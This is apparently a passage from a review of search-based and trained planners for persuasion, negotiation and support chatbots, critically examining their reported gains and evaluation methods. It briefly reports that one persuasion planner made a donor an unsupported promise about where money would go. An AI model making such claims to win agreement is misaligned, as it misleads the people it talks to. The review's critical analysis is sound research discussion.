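SCOPE chooses among complete replies instead of dialogue acts. The chatbot's language model first writes five candidates. For each candidate $a$, SCOPE then calculates how far and in what direction the reply would move the conversation $s$:

$$\tilde{a} = f(s + a) - f(s)$$

Here $f$ is the embedding model and $s + a$ is the conversation with the candidate added at the end. An ordinary planner looks for the reply that solves

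$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

where $T$ is the probability that the conversation moves from $s$ to $s'$ after reply $a$, $R$ is the reward for that turn, and $V(s')$ is the highest expected total reward from there on. SCOPE solves the same problem with vectors in place of text:

$$\arg\max_{\tilde{a}} \sum_{\tilde{s}'} \tilde{T}(\tilde{s},\tilde{a},\tilde{s}')\,\big(\tilde{R}(\tilde{s},\tilde{a},\tilde{s}') + \gamma \tilde{V}(\tilde{s}')\big)$$

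Chen and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution if every conversation has its own unique vector and the learned models $\tilde{T}$ and $\tilde{R}$ match the true probabilities and rewards exactly. They accept that such exact models may be impossible in practice, so the case for SCOPE depends on its experiments.

The transition model $\tilde{T}$ consists of two networks. One predicts where the chatbot's next reply will move the conversation, and the other predicts where the person's answer will move it. Chen and colleagues trained both in six to eight hours on a single high-end graphics card, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

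People answer the same message in different ways, but a single network would always make the same prediction. SCOPE's main version therefore uses four copies of each network, each trained from a different random start on a different split of the data. The predicted vectors point in roughly the right direction but tend to be too short, probably because each copy averages over many possible replies. The predictions are also less accurate for people's messages, where a planner that tries to influence people most needs accuracy, than for the chatbot's.

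For the reward, another model $F$ estimates how much the conversation has earned so far, and the reward for a turn is the change in this estimate:

$$\tilde{R}(\tilde{s},\tilde{a},\tilde{s}') \approx F(\tilde{s}') - F(\tilde{s})$$

In one experiment, the reward was the length of the person's messages, as a rough measure of engagement. If the estimated total rises from 80 to 110 tokens (words or parts of words), the reward for that turn is 30. Another experiment rewarded low scores for harmful content. One version of the transition model often predicted the wrong harm scores even when its predicted vectors were close to correct, so Chen and colleagues had to train it to predict the scores as well as the vectors.

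### What one second of SCOPE buys

SCOPE's rollouts take 0.18 seconds on average because they don't generate text, compared with 16.63 seconds for MCTS with a language model as the simulated user. With one second of planning per turn, SCOPE earned more reward than ordinary MCTS did with 70 seconds.

At those average speeds, SCOPE completes about six rollouts in one second, while ordinary search completes about four in 70 seconds. Four rollouts aren't enough to try each of the five candidate replies once. So the result shows that SCOPE is much faster, but not that its vectors predict conversations as well as written simulations do. An ordinary search with 50 rollouts might have done better than either, but it would have taken about 14 minutes per turn.

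Searching further ahead improved SCOPE's choices up to a depth of about four turns, after which the gains levelled off. Chen and colleagues conclude that the planner doesn't need to search very deeply to judge a reply. But their test conversations lasted only five turns, so a deeper search mostly planned for turns that never took place. The result may not hold for longer conversations, such as the fundraising chat in which GDP-Zero didn't ask for a donation until its seventh turn.

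The user in these tests was also a language model, Mistral-Nemo, although SCOPE had learned from real people's messages. The ordinary search had to predict Mistral-Nemo's replies too, using a Llama 3 model as its simulated user. The comparison was fair in that neither planner could practise on Mistral-Nemo, but it doesn't measure how well SCOPE predicts people.

### Replacing the tree with one weight per act

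Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, keep the written simulations but drop the tree. Their planner, NRPA-GD, adapts an algorithm called nested rollout policy adaptation, which other researchers had applied to puzzles and route planning. It needs no training. It stores one number for each dialogue act, a weight $\pi(a)$, and converts the weights into probabilities with the softmax function:

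$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\pi(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\pi(b)}}$$

NRPA-GD starts from the current point in the real conversation and draws an act at random with these probabilities. A language model writes the system's line and the user's reply, and then NRPA-GD draws another act. This repeats until the simulated conversation reaches its goal or a limit of ten turns. A success scores 1 minus 0.001 for each turn, so a success in three turns (0.997) scores slightly higher than one in seven (0.993).

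After each simulated conversation, NRPA-GD shifts its weights towards the acts in the best one so far. It goes through that conversation act by act. For each act $a$, it first lowers every weight in proportion to the act's probability and then raises the weight of $a$:

$$\pi(b) \leftarrow \pi(b) - \alpha P(b) \;\text{ for every act } b, \qquad \pi(a) \leftarrow \pi(a) + \alpha$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the step size. In the example below there are four acts, all weights start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 1. The best conversation so far used an emotion appeal and then a donation request. The probabilities $P$ keep their starting values until the update has gone through the whole sequence.

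| Act | Starting probability | Weight after the first act | Weight after both acts | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion appeal | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 37% |
| Donation request | 25% | −0.25 | 0.50 | 37% |
| Logical appeal | 25% | −0.25 | −0.50 | 13% |
| Greeting | 25% | −0.25 | −0.50 | 13% |

A few updates like this concentrate the simulations on acts that have worked. But each act has only one weight, regardless of the turn or what the person has just said. In the example, a donation request is now as likely at the start of the next simulation as after an emotion appeal. NRPA-GD preserves the order of acts only in the best sequence, which it stores separately.

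NRPA-GD is also more easily skewed by lucky simulations than GDP-Zero is. A tree search averages the scores of an act, while NRPA-GD keeps the single best conversation. If every sequence of acts succeeds one time in five, ten simulations will include at least one success 89% of the time, and NRPA-GD will favour whichever sequence happened to produce it. This isn't a problem in a puzzle, where the same moves always lead to the same result.

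NRPA-GD can nest one search inside another. At level 1, it runs up to ten simulated conversations and updates the weights after each. At level 2, it runs up to ten complete level-1 searches, and uses the best sequence so far to set the starting weights for the next one. That could mean 100 conversations, although each level stops early if it no longer finds anything better. Wang and colleagues report these times:

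| Planner | PersuasionForGood | ESConv |
|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero, 50 simulations | 636 seconds | 431 seconds |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 239 seconds | 287 seconds |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 1,039 seconds | 1,033 seconds |

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether these times are per turn, but GDP-Zero's 636 seconds is close to the 740 seconds per turn that Yu and colleagues measured for the same number of simulations. In persuasion, level 1 took 38% of GDP-Zero's time, and a ChatGPT judge also preferred its lines more often.

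However, the comparison uses GDP-Zero's slowest setting. The version that talked to real people ran ten simulations and took 36 seconds per turn. NRPA-GD may get more out of its simulations, but if its times are per turn, a person would wait four minutes for each message at level 1 and 17 minutes at level 2, which is too slow for a live chat.

### Limiting the search to a procedure

Some conversations have a standard procedure, and a planner can save work by not simulating moves that break it. When a bank's chatbot helps a customer activate a credit card, it must verify the customer's identity before setting a password. *ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) represents such a procedure as a graph. The nodes are the chatbot's acts and the customer's possible states, such as "cardholder" or "indecisive", and the arrows show which nodes can follow which. A language model drafts the graph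 from a description of the task before the conversation begins.

During the conversation, ChatSOP runs MCTS guided by the graph. Each time the search expands a node, the language model samples possible next moves using the nearby part of the graph, including the next two levels. The simulated conversations follow the graph in the same way. The planner can still depart from the procedure, for example by trying once more to persuade a hesitant customer when the procedure has no such step.

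The graphs make the tree much narrower. Those in Li and colleagues' dataset have 899 nodes and 1,058 arrows in total, or about 1.2 arrows per node, so at most points the procedure allows only one next step, whereas GDP-Zero chooses among seven acts at every turn.

Even so, the search remains expensive. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next act, all with the same kind of procedure graph and a large Llama 3 model:

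| Method | Time per turn | Cost per turn | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no search | 2.64 seconds | $0.055 | 22% |
| Tree of Thoughts, another search method | 28.16 seconds | $0.680 | 39% |
| ChatSOP | 19.52 seconds | $0.456 | 41% |

ChatSOP costs about a third less than the other search. Compared with no search, it nearly doubles the success rate but costs eight times as much, adding 40 cents per message.

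ChatSOP's scoring formula has an odd feature. Li and colleagues define the value of a move as

$$Q = \lambda\,\big(L + (1-\lambda)\,T\big)$$

where $L$ is the share of the language model's yes-or-no judgements that call the move logical, and $T$ is a bonus for completing the task. They set $\lambda$ to 1, which removes $T$ altogether. If their code follows the printed formula, the search looks for the most sensible conversation and not the one most likely to succeed. The goal then affects the choice only through the graph and the prompts.

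The graph also has to be accurate. The best model that Li and colleagues trained scored 77 out of 100 for how well the paths through its graphs matched the correct ones. When they gave the chatbot graphs of different quality, better graphs barely helped until they were fairly accurate.

### Moving the work into training

DPDP's policy model learns from the search and then replaces it on most turns. Other systems need no search during the live chat. In *DialogXpert*, Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025) argue that DPDP's gap rule can start an unnecessary search or skip a necessary one. In their system, a language model proposes four dialogue acts at each turn, a small network estimates the long-term value of each, and the system normally uses the act with the highest value. A further prompt labels the person's emotional state, and both the language model and the network use this label.

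The network learns to value preparation through a method called Q-learning. During practice conversations between language models, training moves its estimate for each act towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the conversation after the reply, and the last term is the network's estimate for the best next act. Suppose a question about past giving brings no immediate reward but leads to a point where a donation request has an estimated value of 0.80. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the question is $0.9 \times 0.80 = 0.72$. If the network's current estimate for the question is 0.40, training raises it toward 0.72. Over many conversations, the value of a donation spreads back to the earlier moves that made it more likely, much as backpropagation spreads a score up a search tree.

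Rakib and colleagues count 4 language model calls per step for DialogXpert, compared with about 30 for a DPDP search. The comparison leaves out DPDP's fast path, which needs 3 calls. DialogXpert therefore makes far fewer calls on the turns that DPDP would search and one more call on the rest.

The language model's shortlist may matter more than the network. In the setting used for the main results, DialogXpert picks a candidate without using the network's values half the time. The network does help, but without reinforcement learning the success rate in negotiation fell only from 97% to 88%.

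*RPS* (2026) applies a similar method to getting information out of people, as when a lawyer questions a suspect. A small network picks the language model's next prompt and learns to do so in 500 simulated conversations of ten rounds each.

Lu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MCTSr-Zero*, do use a tree search, but only to write training data for a counselling chatbot. Each node in their tree is a draft reply. The search can revise a promising draft or start again with new instructions, which it writes using criticism of an earlier draft. A language model scores each draft several times from 0 to 10 against 16 standards for good counselling, and the search combines the scores like this:

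$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{lowest score} + \text{average score})$$

Scores of 8, 8 and 2 average 6 but give a value of only 4, while three scores of 6 give 6. The search therefore avoids drafts that score well on most readings but badly on one. Lu and colleagues trained a model called PsyLLM on the resulting dialogues, and it can reply without search.

Unlike GDP-Zero's search, this one compares drafts of the same reply without simulating how the client would answer each one. PsyLLM can learn from it to write replies that meet the standards, but the scores don't directly reward a reply for making a later step easier.

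### The price of a cheaper turn

GDP-Zero is slow, but a developer can give it a new goal by rewriting its prompts. An operator can also read the simulated replies that led to a choice. The faster planners tend to lose one or both of these advantages.

| Planner | What a new goal requires | Readable simulations in a live chat |
|---|---|---|
| DPDP | Example conversations with labels, then hours of practice | Only on turns with a search |
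| SCOPE | A new reward model | None |
| NRPA-GD | New prompts and acts | Yes |
| ChatSOP | A task description and an accurate procedure | Yes |
| DialogXpert | New practice conversations and a retrained network | None |
| MCTSr-Zero | New standards, another search and more training | None |

Suppose a charity first wants as many donors as possible but later prefers fewer, larger gifts. A developer could quickly adapt GDP-Zero by changing the reaction labels and their values. DPDP's policy model, however, would still favour the acts that won small donations. Searching more often wouldn't fully correct this, because the same model supplies the search's prior.

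DialogXpert's network still worked when Rakib and colleagues trained it on one emotional support dataset and tested it on another without retraining. But the two datasets have similar situations and the same kinds of acts, so this was a much smaller change than moving from counselling to fundraising.

In principle, SCOPE should adapt more easily, because its transition model predicts how conversations develop whatever the goal, so only the reward model would have to change. But to train a reward model for fundraising, Chen and colleagues would need conversations with known donations. The transition model might also predict badly, because it was trained on general chats with an AI assistant, which rarely include someone asking for money.

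SCOPE's choices are also the hardest to check. In one example, the user asks the chatbot to name a favourite Hollywood actor and actress. One of the five candidate replies just names Tom Hanks and Emma Stone, while another opens with "That's a tough one!" and praises the same two actors and their films. A planner that looked one turn ahead gave the plain reply its highest score. SCOPE scored the plain reply at 2.93 and the chattier one at 3.44, because it predicted that the chattier one would lead the user to write more. An operator could read GDP-Zero's simulated answers and notice implausible ones, but can't do the same with SCOPE's, which are lists of 4,096 numbers.

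## What gains have been reported, and who judged them?

Each of these planners outperformed the systems it was compared with in the paper that introduced it, but the papers used different judges. Some researchers asked a language model to compare two replies, or let the planner talk to a simulated user. Others showed transcripts to human annotators or had people talk to the chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from language models and simulated users because they are cheap. GDP-Zero's trial with people produced 111 usable surveys, split among three systems.

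### A language model as judge

Yu and colleagues first used ChatGPT as the judge. They took the same 20 conversations as in the ablations and stopped at 154 points where the persuader was about to speak. At each point they generated one line with GDP-Zero and one with ChatGPT alone, then asked ChatGPT which would better help convince the other person to donate, allowing "can't tell" as an answer. They asked five times for each pair and took the majority answer.

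| Simulations per turn | Starting value $Q_0$ | GDP-Zero preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 50.9% |
| 20 | 0 | 53.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 59.3% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 53.0% |

A judge with no preference would give 50%. With 154 comparisons, each percentage has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 8 points, so the results near 51% and 53% can't be distinguished from no gain. The 59.3% is probably a real preference. The 57.8% is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues chose that setting for their trial with people, but moving $Q_0$ in either direction removes most of the gain, and the best of several settings usually looks better than it is.

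Yu and colleagues also compared ChatGPT alone and GDP-Zero with lines written by the human persuaders. ChatGPT alone won 88.8% of the time. GDP-Zero won between 87.2% and 90.7%, with no upward trend as the number of simulations rose from 5 to 50. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT, which was the judge, may favour its own writing, which would explain why the human lines lost so heavily.

The judge was also biased by the order of the options. When Yu and colleagues gave it two identical replies, it chose option A 95% of the time, so they randomised the order in every comparison. This stops the bias from favouring either system, but the judge may still have chosen some replies by position. If it did so in half of the pairs and preferred GDP-Zero's line in 68% of the rest, the choices made by position would split evenly and the overall figure would be 59%. The overall figure may therefore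 understate the judge's preference.

The judge's preference also correlated with the number of words in a reply ($r = 0.29$), so length accounts for about 8% of the variation. Yu and colleagues point out that a longer reply can be more persuasive for good reasons, such as answering more of the person's concerns. In one of their examples, the person asks what the charity does and adds that they don't like donating "just for promotion". ChatGPT's reply lists the charity's services. GDP-Zero's longer reply also lists them, then promises that the money will go to these programmes and not to promotion. This addresses the worry, but nothing in the prompts supports the promise, and the judge had no way to check it.

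A bigger weakness than these biases is that ChatGPT compared single lines, with no conversation after them. A question that prepares for a later request gets credit only if ChatGPT predicts how the rest of the conversation would go.

Yu and colleagues also found that the judge preferred GDP-Zero's reply 70.6% of the time after a negative message from the other person and 59.3% after a positive one. They take this as a sign that planning helps most with reluctant people. The smallest counts that produce these percentages are 12 out of 17 and 16 out of 27. If those are the real counts, changing two of the judge's answers would erase the difference.

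Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, writing the lines and ChatGPT still judging. GDP-Zero won 58.7% of the persuasion comparisons, close to the original 59.3%, and 52.0% of the emotional support comparisons. Their own planner, NRPA-GD, won 68.6% and 63.4% at level 1, and 77.5% and 74.5% at level 2. Its leads over GDP-Zero at level 2, around 20 points, are too large to be due to chance. But NRPA-GD searches through dozens of conversations for one that a language model scores well, so it ought to do well when a language model is also the judge.

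### Simulated users

Deng and colleagues use a simulated user so that each conversation can run to its end. One language model plays the system, another plays the user, and a third judges after each exchange whether the conversation has reached its goal. The success rate is the share of conversations that reach the goal within eight turns. Average turns is the mean number of turns a conversation takes to reach the goal or the eight-turn limit, so lower is better.

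In price negotiation, any deal counts as a success, even a terrible one. Researchers therefore also report the sale-to-list ratio, which measures how much of the gap between the two target prices the buyer won:

$$\text{SL} = \frac{\text{deal price} - \text{seller's target}}{\text{buyer's target} - \text{seller's target}}$$

Suppose a seller lists a bicycle at $100 and the buyer hopes to pay $70. A deal at $85 scores (85 − 100)/(70 − 100) = 0.5. Paying $70 scores 1, and paying the full $100 or failing to reach a deal scores 0.

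The next table compares plain ChatGPT with three planners on the same test cases: 130 in emotional support (ESConv), 113 in tutoring (CIMA) and 188 in negotiation (CraigslistBargain), where the system plays the buyer. The planner PPDPP, which Deng and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, doesn't search. The ESConv and CIMA cells give the success rate and the average number of turns.

| Planner | ESConv | CIMA | Deals in CraigslistBargain | Turns | Buyer's share (SL) |
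|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ChatGPT | 77%, 5.10 | 69%, 3.89 | 38% | 6.47 | 0.16 |
| PPDPP | 85%, 4.56 | 84%, 3.03 | 61% | 5.62 | 0.34 |
| DPDP, no search | 90%, 3.61 | 95%, 2.24 | 74% | 5.03 | 0.41 |
| DPDP, search on about half the turns | 97%, 2.95 | 98%, 2.28 | 95% | 2.77 | 0.31 |
| DPDP, search on every turn | 99%, 2.13 | 97%, 2.49 | 97% | 2.78 | 0.27 |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 100%, 3.85 | 100%, 1.08 | 100% | 3.11 | 0.64 |
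| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 100%, 3.65 | 100%, 1.03 | 100% | 2.61 | 0.52 |

Some of the reported scores, which would mean that planning has solved all three tasks, are hard to believe. With NRPA-GD, the student usually masters the translation after a single reply, but the student is played by a language model that is proficient in Italian and instructed to pretend otherwise. He et al. call their own average of about two turns for emotional support "clearly unrealistic". One reason for such scores is that the same model often plays the user in both the search and the test.

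Deng and colleagues checked the model that judges success by comparing its labels with human ones on 50 conversations per task. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was between 93 and 95 out of 100 when they averaged ten answers, and between 88 and 91 with a single answer. Even so, He and colleagues think ChatGPT's tendency to declare a patient's problem solved too early affected PPDPP's results as well as their own.

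GDP-Zero is missing from the table because Yu and colleagues tested it only on persuasion. The closest substitute is a version of DPDP that, like GDP-Zero, searches on every turn with a prior from ChatGPT. This version of DPDP succeeded in 98% of emotional support cases and 75% of tutoring cases.

For the other two tasks, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran GDP-Zero and PPDPP as baselines for a new planner, *METRO*. METRO extracts strategies from old transcripts before the chat and looks up the relevant ones during it, without any tree search. Each system faced 200 simulated users per task, each with a personality trait and a decision-making style.

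| Planner | Persuasion success | Turns | Deals in negotiation | Turns | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 62% | 4.56 | 18.5% | 5.89 | 0.15 |
| PPDPP | 73% | 4.67 | 25% | 5.62 | 0.15 |
| GDP-Zero | 66% | 5.35 | 49.5% | 6.16 | 0.13 |
| METRO | 78% | 4.76 | 57.5% | 5.38 | 0.19 |

PPDPP closed 61% of deals in the first table but 25% here, with the same eight-turn limit. The main change is that the simulated sellers now have personalities and resist more. A success rate therefore depends on the simulated user as well as the planner, so comparing rates from different papers can easily mislead.

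In persuasion, GDP-Zero succeeded 132 times and plain GPT-3.5 succeeded 124 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues also replaced GDP-Zero's persuasive moves, such as emotional and logical appeals, with the haggling moves from CraigslistBargain. It then succeeded slightly more often, 69.5% of the time, but took about two more turns. The planner's choice of move therefore probably doesn't matter much to these simulated donors.

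### More deals at worse prices

Search can improve one measure and worsen another, most clearly in negotiation. DPDP closed 74% of deals without search and 97% when it searched on every turn, but the buyer's share fell from 0.41 to 0.27.

The fall is steeper among the deals that DPDP closed. The average counts failed negotiations as 0, so dividing it by the success rate gives the share in closed deals, which fell from about 0.55 to 0.28. For the $100 bicycle, the buyer pays about $83 without search and about $92 with it.

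He and colleagues suggest that search is more prone to compromise because it ends a dialogue once the benefit passes a preset threshold, whereas the trained policy model learned to favour more profitable dialogues. The list of acts may also contribute. One act is to agree with the seller's proposal, which is a quick way to reach a deal. Another is to propose a counter-price, but ChatGPT chooses the price rather than the planner. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT compromises more than the other two models they tried, perhaps because it picks prices close to those already mentioned.

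When PPDPP was trained only to imitate people, it closed 66% of deals with a share of 0.23. Reinforcement learning raised the share to 0.34 but lowered the deal rate to 61%. Deng and colleagues expected this, since a buyer who pushes harder for a low price makes the seller less willing to agree.

Whether search helped DPDP therefore depends on what the buyer wants. A buyer who needs the bicycle today may gladly pay $92, while one with three other sellers to try would do better with the version that fails a quarter of the time. Search made DPDP a worse negotiator as measured by the sale-to-list ratio, even though that ratio already counts every failure as 0.

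NRPA-GD seems to avoid the trade-off, reaching a deal every time and getting a larger share than any version of DPDP. The reason isn't obvious, because its reward depends only on success and the number of turns, not on the price. Deeper search had no consistent effect on the share. From level 1 to level 2, it fell from 0.64 to 0.52 with GPT-3.5 but rose from 0.63 to 0.64 with GPT-4o mini.

In tutoring, searching on every turn instead of half the turns gave DPDP only one fewer success, but it lengthened the average lesson from 2.28 turns to 2.49. When the trained policy model already favors the one suitable reply, ten noisy simulations add little and can sometimes replace it with a wrong one.

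### Human annotators reading transcripts

Deng and colleagues asked three annotators to compare PPDPP's replies with those of three prompting methods. Ask-an-Expert has the model consult an imagined expert at each turn, ProCoT has it reason about its goal before replying, and ICL-AIF gives it feedback from another model on practice conversations. The table shows how often the annotators preferred PPDPP or the other method overall. The remaining comparisons were ties.

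| Rival | Emotional support | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-an-Expert | 34% to 24% | 31% to 18% |
| ProCoT | 30% to 11% | 27% to 21% |
| ICL-AIF | 29% to 22% | 62% to 4% |

In negotiation, these margins rank the rivals in the same order as the simulated sellers did, with ProCoT closest to PPDPP and ICL-AIF last. That is some reason to think the simulated scores aren't meaningless. In emotional support, annotators found Ask-an-Expert more comforting than PPDPP, by 27% to 14%, even though its success rate was lower.

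In a study by He and colleagues, annotators compared PPDPP with a version of DPDP without search on 50 emotional support dialogues. This version of DPDP gave more advice, while PPDPP expressed more empathy, and the annotators preferred DPDP overall. They judged which assistant could better solve the patient's problem, a question that may favour advice. But when Wang and colleagues asked the same question about NRPA-GD, their annotators preferred level 2, the more empathetic version, over level 1, which gave more concrete suggestions.

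Wang and colleagues compared only the two levels of their own planner. Annotators have judged trained planners against prompting, and more search against less, but none of these studies had them compare a planner that uses tree search with the same system without it. The annotators were also outsiders whom nobody was trying to convince, so they could judge only which reply looked more convincing.

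### GDP-Zero's trial with people

Yu and colleagues ran that comparison with people who talked to the chatbot themselves. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them $15 an hour and told them they were talking to a chatbot. Of 216 respondents, 74 never reached or completed the survey. The team removed another 31 who couldn't name the charity or had written fewer than three different sentences. That left 40 surveys for GDP-Zero, 35 for ChatGPT without search and 36 for RAP, an earlier system that picks its acts with rules based on expert knowledge. ChatGPT wrote the sentences for all three systems.

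The first row below is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others are on a scale from 1 to 5. Standard deviations are in brackets, and the last column shows the results Yu and colleagues marked as statistically significant.

| Survey item | RAP | ChatGPT | GDP-Zero | Marked as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating | 0.72 (0.38) | 0.73 (0.38) | 0.79 (0.37) | None |
| Increased my intention to donate | 4.08 (0.68) | 3.77 (0.90) | 4.30 (0.71) | GDP-Zero, p < 0.01 |
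| Strong arguments | 3.89 (0.97) | 3.91 (0.99) | 4.28 (0.74) | GDP-Zero, p < 0.05 |
| Convincing | 4.11 (0.74) | 4.10 (0.70) | 4.38 (0.66) | GDP-Zero, p < 0.01 |
| Diverse strategies | 3.98 (0.80) | 3.83 (1.03) | 3.95 (0.82) | None |
| Natural | 4.25 (0.68) | 4.03 (0.65) | 4.38 (0.62) | GDP-Zero, p < 0.01 |
| Relevant | 4.64 (0.54) | 4.31 (0.86) | 4.59 (0.49) | RAP, p < 0.05 |
| Coherent | 4.28 (0.65) | 4.06 (0.89) | 4.42 (0.49) | GDP-Zero, p < 0.05 |

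The survey also asked whether the chatbot was manipulative, and GDP-Zero got the lowest rating on that item.

The probability of donating is the item closest to the chatbot's goal. GDP-Zero's advantage over ChatGPT is 0.06, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37^2}{40} + \frac{0.38^2}{35}} \approx 0.087$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.11 to 0.23, so search may have made people much more willing to donate, or slightly less willing. To detect a true difference of 0.06 reliably, the trial would have needed about 600 people per system. The standard deviations are also close to the largest possible for these averages, so most people must have answered near 0 or near 1, in effect no or yes. Nearly three-quarters of those who talked to ChatGPT without search in effect said yes.

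The ratings give better support for GDP-Zero. A two-sided t-test on the published averages confirms that people who talked to it reported a larger increase in their intention to donate than those who talked to ChatGPT (p ≈ 0.007), and that they found it more natural and more coherent. For strong arguments and convincingness, the same test gives p-values of about 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Yu and colleagues may have used a different test.

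The paper also concludes that GDP-Zero surpasses RAP. GDP-Zero's average is higher on most items, but none of the differences is significant on the same t-test. The trial therefore shows that people liked GDP-Zero better than ChatGPT choosing its own acts, but not whether ten simulations per turn work better than a good set of hand-written rules, which run almost instantly.

Nearly half of the respondents dropped out or were excluded, and Yu and colleagues don't say how many of these people had talked to each system. If GDP-Zero's 35-second waits made impatient people quit, those who stayed may have been unusually favorable toward it. However, GDP-Zero had the most completed surveys, which is mild evidence against this.

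The outcome here was a survey answer rather than a real donation. In the original PersuasionForGood conversations, a donation came out of the worker's payment for the task, whereas here it cost nothing to tell a polite chatbot that you would probably give.

### Later tests with people

Wizwand's *Price Negotiation on CB Human Interaction*, an online leaderboard, lists GDP-Zero with a 45% success rate at haggling with people. The figure comes from METRO, where Yang and colleagues also report the 49.5% against simulated sellers. (The leaderboard labels the sale-to-list ratio "Seller Loss", apparently a wrong guess at what "SL" stands for.) These are the results with people:

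| Planner | Persuasion success | Deals in negotiation | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 33% | 28% | 0.29 |
| ICL-AIF | 58% | 45% | 0.35 |
| PPDPP | 63% | 38% | 0.22 |
| GDP-Zero | 60% | 45% | 0.38 |
| METRO | 66% | 48% | 0.41 |

GDP-Zero's advantage over plain GPT-3.5 in persuasion is 27 points with human participants, compared with 4 with simulated users. The study had only five human participants, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence yet for tree search. The percentages are consistent with about 60 conversations per system and task, or a dozen per participant. Conversations with the same person aren't independent, so one participant who disliked the plain chatbot could account for much of the gap.

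The other rows also make it hard to attribute the gains to tree search. ICL-AIF and PPDPP don't search during the chat, yet they persuaded people about as often as GDP-Zero did. METRO doesn't search either, and it did best on every measure in the table. The results suggest that some strategic guidance helps, but they don't show that it has to come from simulating the conversation.

*DiPS* (2026) reports a test of a related kind of planner, which selects a dialogue policy to persuade residents to evacuate in an emergency. Human participants each chose a resident to play, talked to three systems in random order, and then reported whether they were convinced. The systems were DiPS, a model with no examples to follow, and a model that looks up relevant material before replying. DiPS did best overall. The overall acceptance rate was similar to that in an earlier test with simulated residents,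 but the results for the individual systems were quite different, and for some residents they reversed. In simulation, the simpler systems easily convinced two residents, Bob and Mary, but DiPS had a clear advantage when people played them.

Letting each person try every system is a better design than GDP-Zero's separate groups, because a generous or stubborn participant then affects the results of all the systems. But the participants were role-playing and didn't actually have to leave their homes. Yu and colleagues had avoided negotiation and emotional support for a similar reason. People in those studies may have to invent preferences or problems, which makes the outcome less genuine.

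### The age of the models

Almost all of these results come from old models. GDP-Zero's trial used the April 2023 version of ChatGPT, and the main tests of PPDPP and DPDP used the version from June 2023. Wang and colleagues added GPT-4o mini and two small open models in 2025. Even in 2026, Yang and colleagues ran their chatbots on GPT-3.5. None of these studies uses a leading 2026 model to repeat the comparison between GDP-Zero and a chatbot without planning.

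The gain from search could have grown or shrunk since then. A stronger model may choose a sensible act without simulations, as the trained policy model did in tutoring, so search would add less. It may also write more realistic replies for the simulated user, which would make the search more accurate.

The few results with newer models don't settle this. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o mini as both chatbot and user, NRPA-GD's success rate at level 1 in emotional support fell from 100% to 94.6%, and the conversations grew from 3.85 turns to 5.28. The newer simulated patient may have been harder to satisfy. A model with 0.6 billion parameters couldn't complete the emotional support task at all, yet it scored 100% in tutoring and got the buyer a share of 0.63 in negotiation at level 2. Wang and colleagues present this as a success for their planner, but it could equally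 mean that those two tests are too easy to distinguish a good planner from a bad one.

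## How closely do simulated users match real people?

Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, distinguishes communicative fidelity, which is how closely a simulated user's way of talking matches a real person's, from decision fidelity, which is how closely its decisions do. A simulated donor may have only one of these. It might write stiff, polite paragraphs but donate exactly when a real person would, or type as casually as a real person but always donate.

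A planner depends mostly on decision fidelity, because its search compares the simulated results of different acts. Suppose that at some point in a fundraising chat, an emotional appeal would lead 30% of real people to donate and a question would lead 40% to. If the simulated user overstates both rates by 20 points, the search estimates 50% and 60% and still picks the question. But if it overstates the rate by 30 points after the appeal and only 10 after the question, the estimates are 60% and 50%, and the search picks the appeal instead. Errors that vary with the chatbot's act therefore harm planning the most, while an error that is the same for every act mainly inflates the success rates that researchers report.

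### Sounding like a person

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language models with real people in the role of a customer. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which an AI agent does customer service work such as changing flights or handling returns, normally for a simulated customer. They had 451 people play the customer, then ran the same agent on the same tasks with the models in that role.

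Their User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty, and reactions when things go wrong. Each averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages, and compares the simulator's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

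$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. ECE measures the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

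| Customer | Communication style | Gap in agent's success (ECE) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 0.117 | 71.1 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

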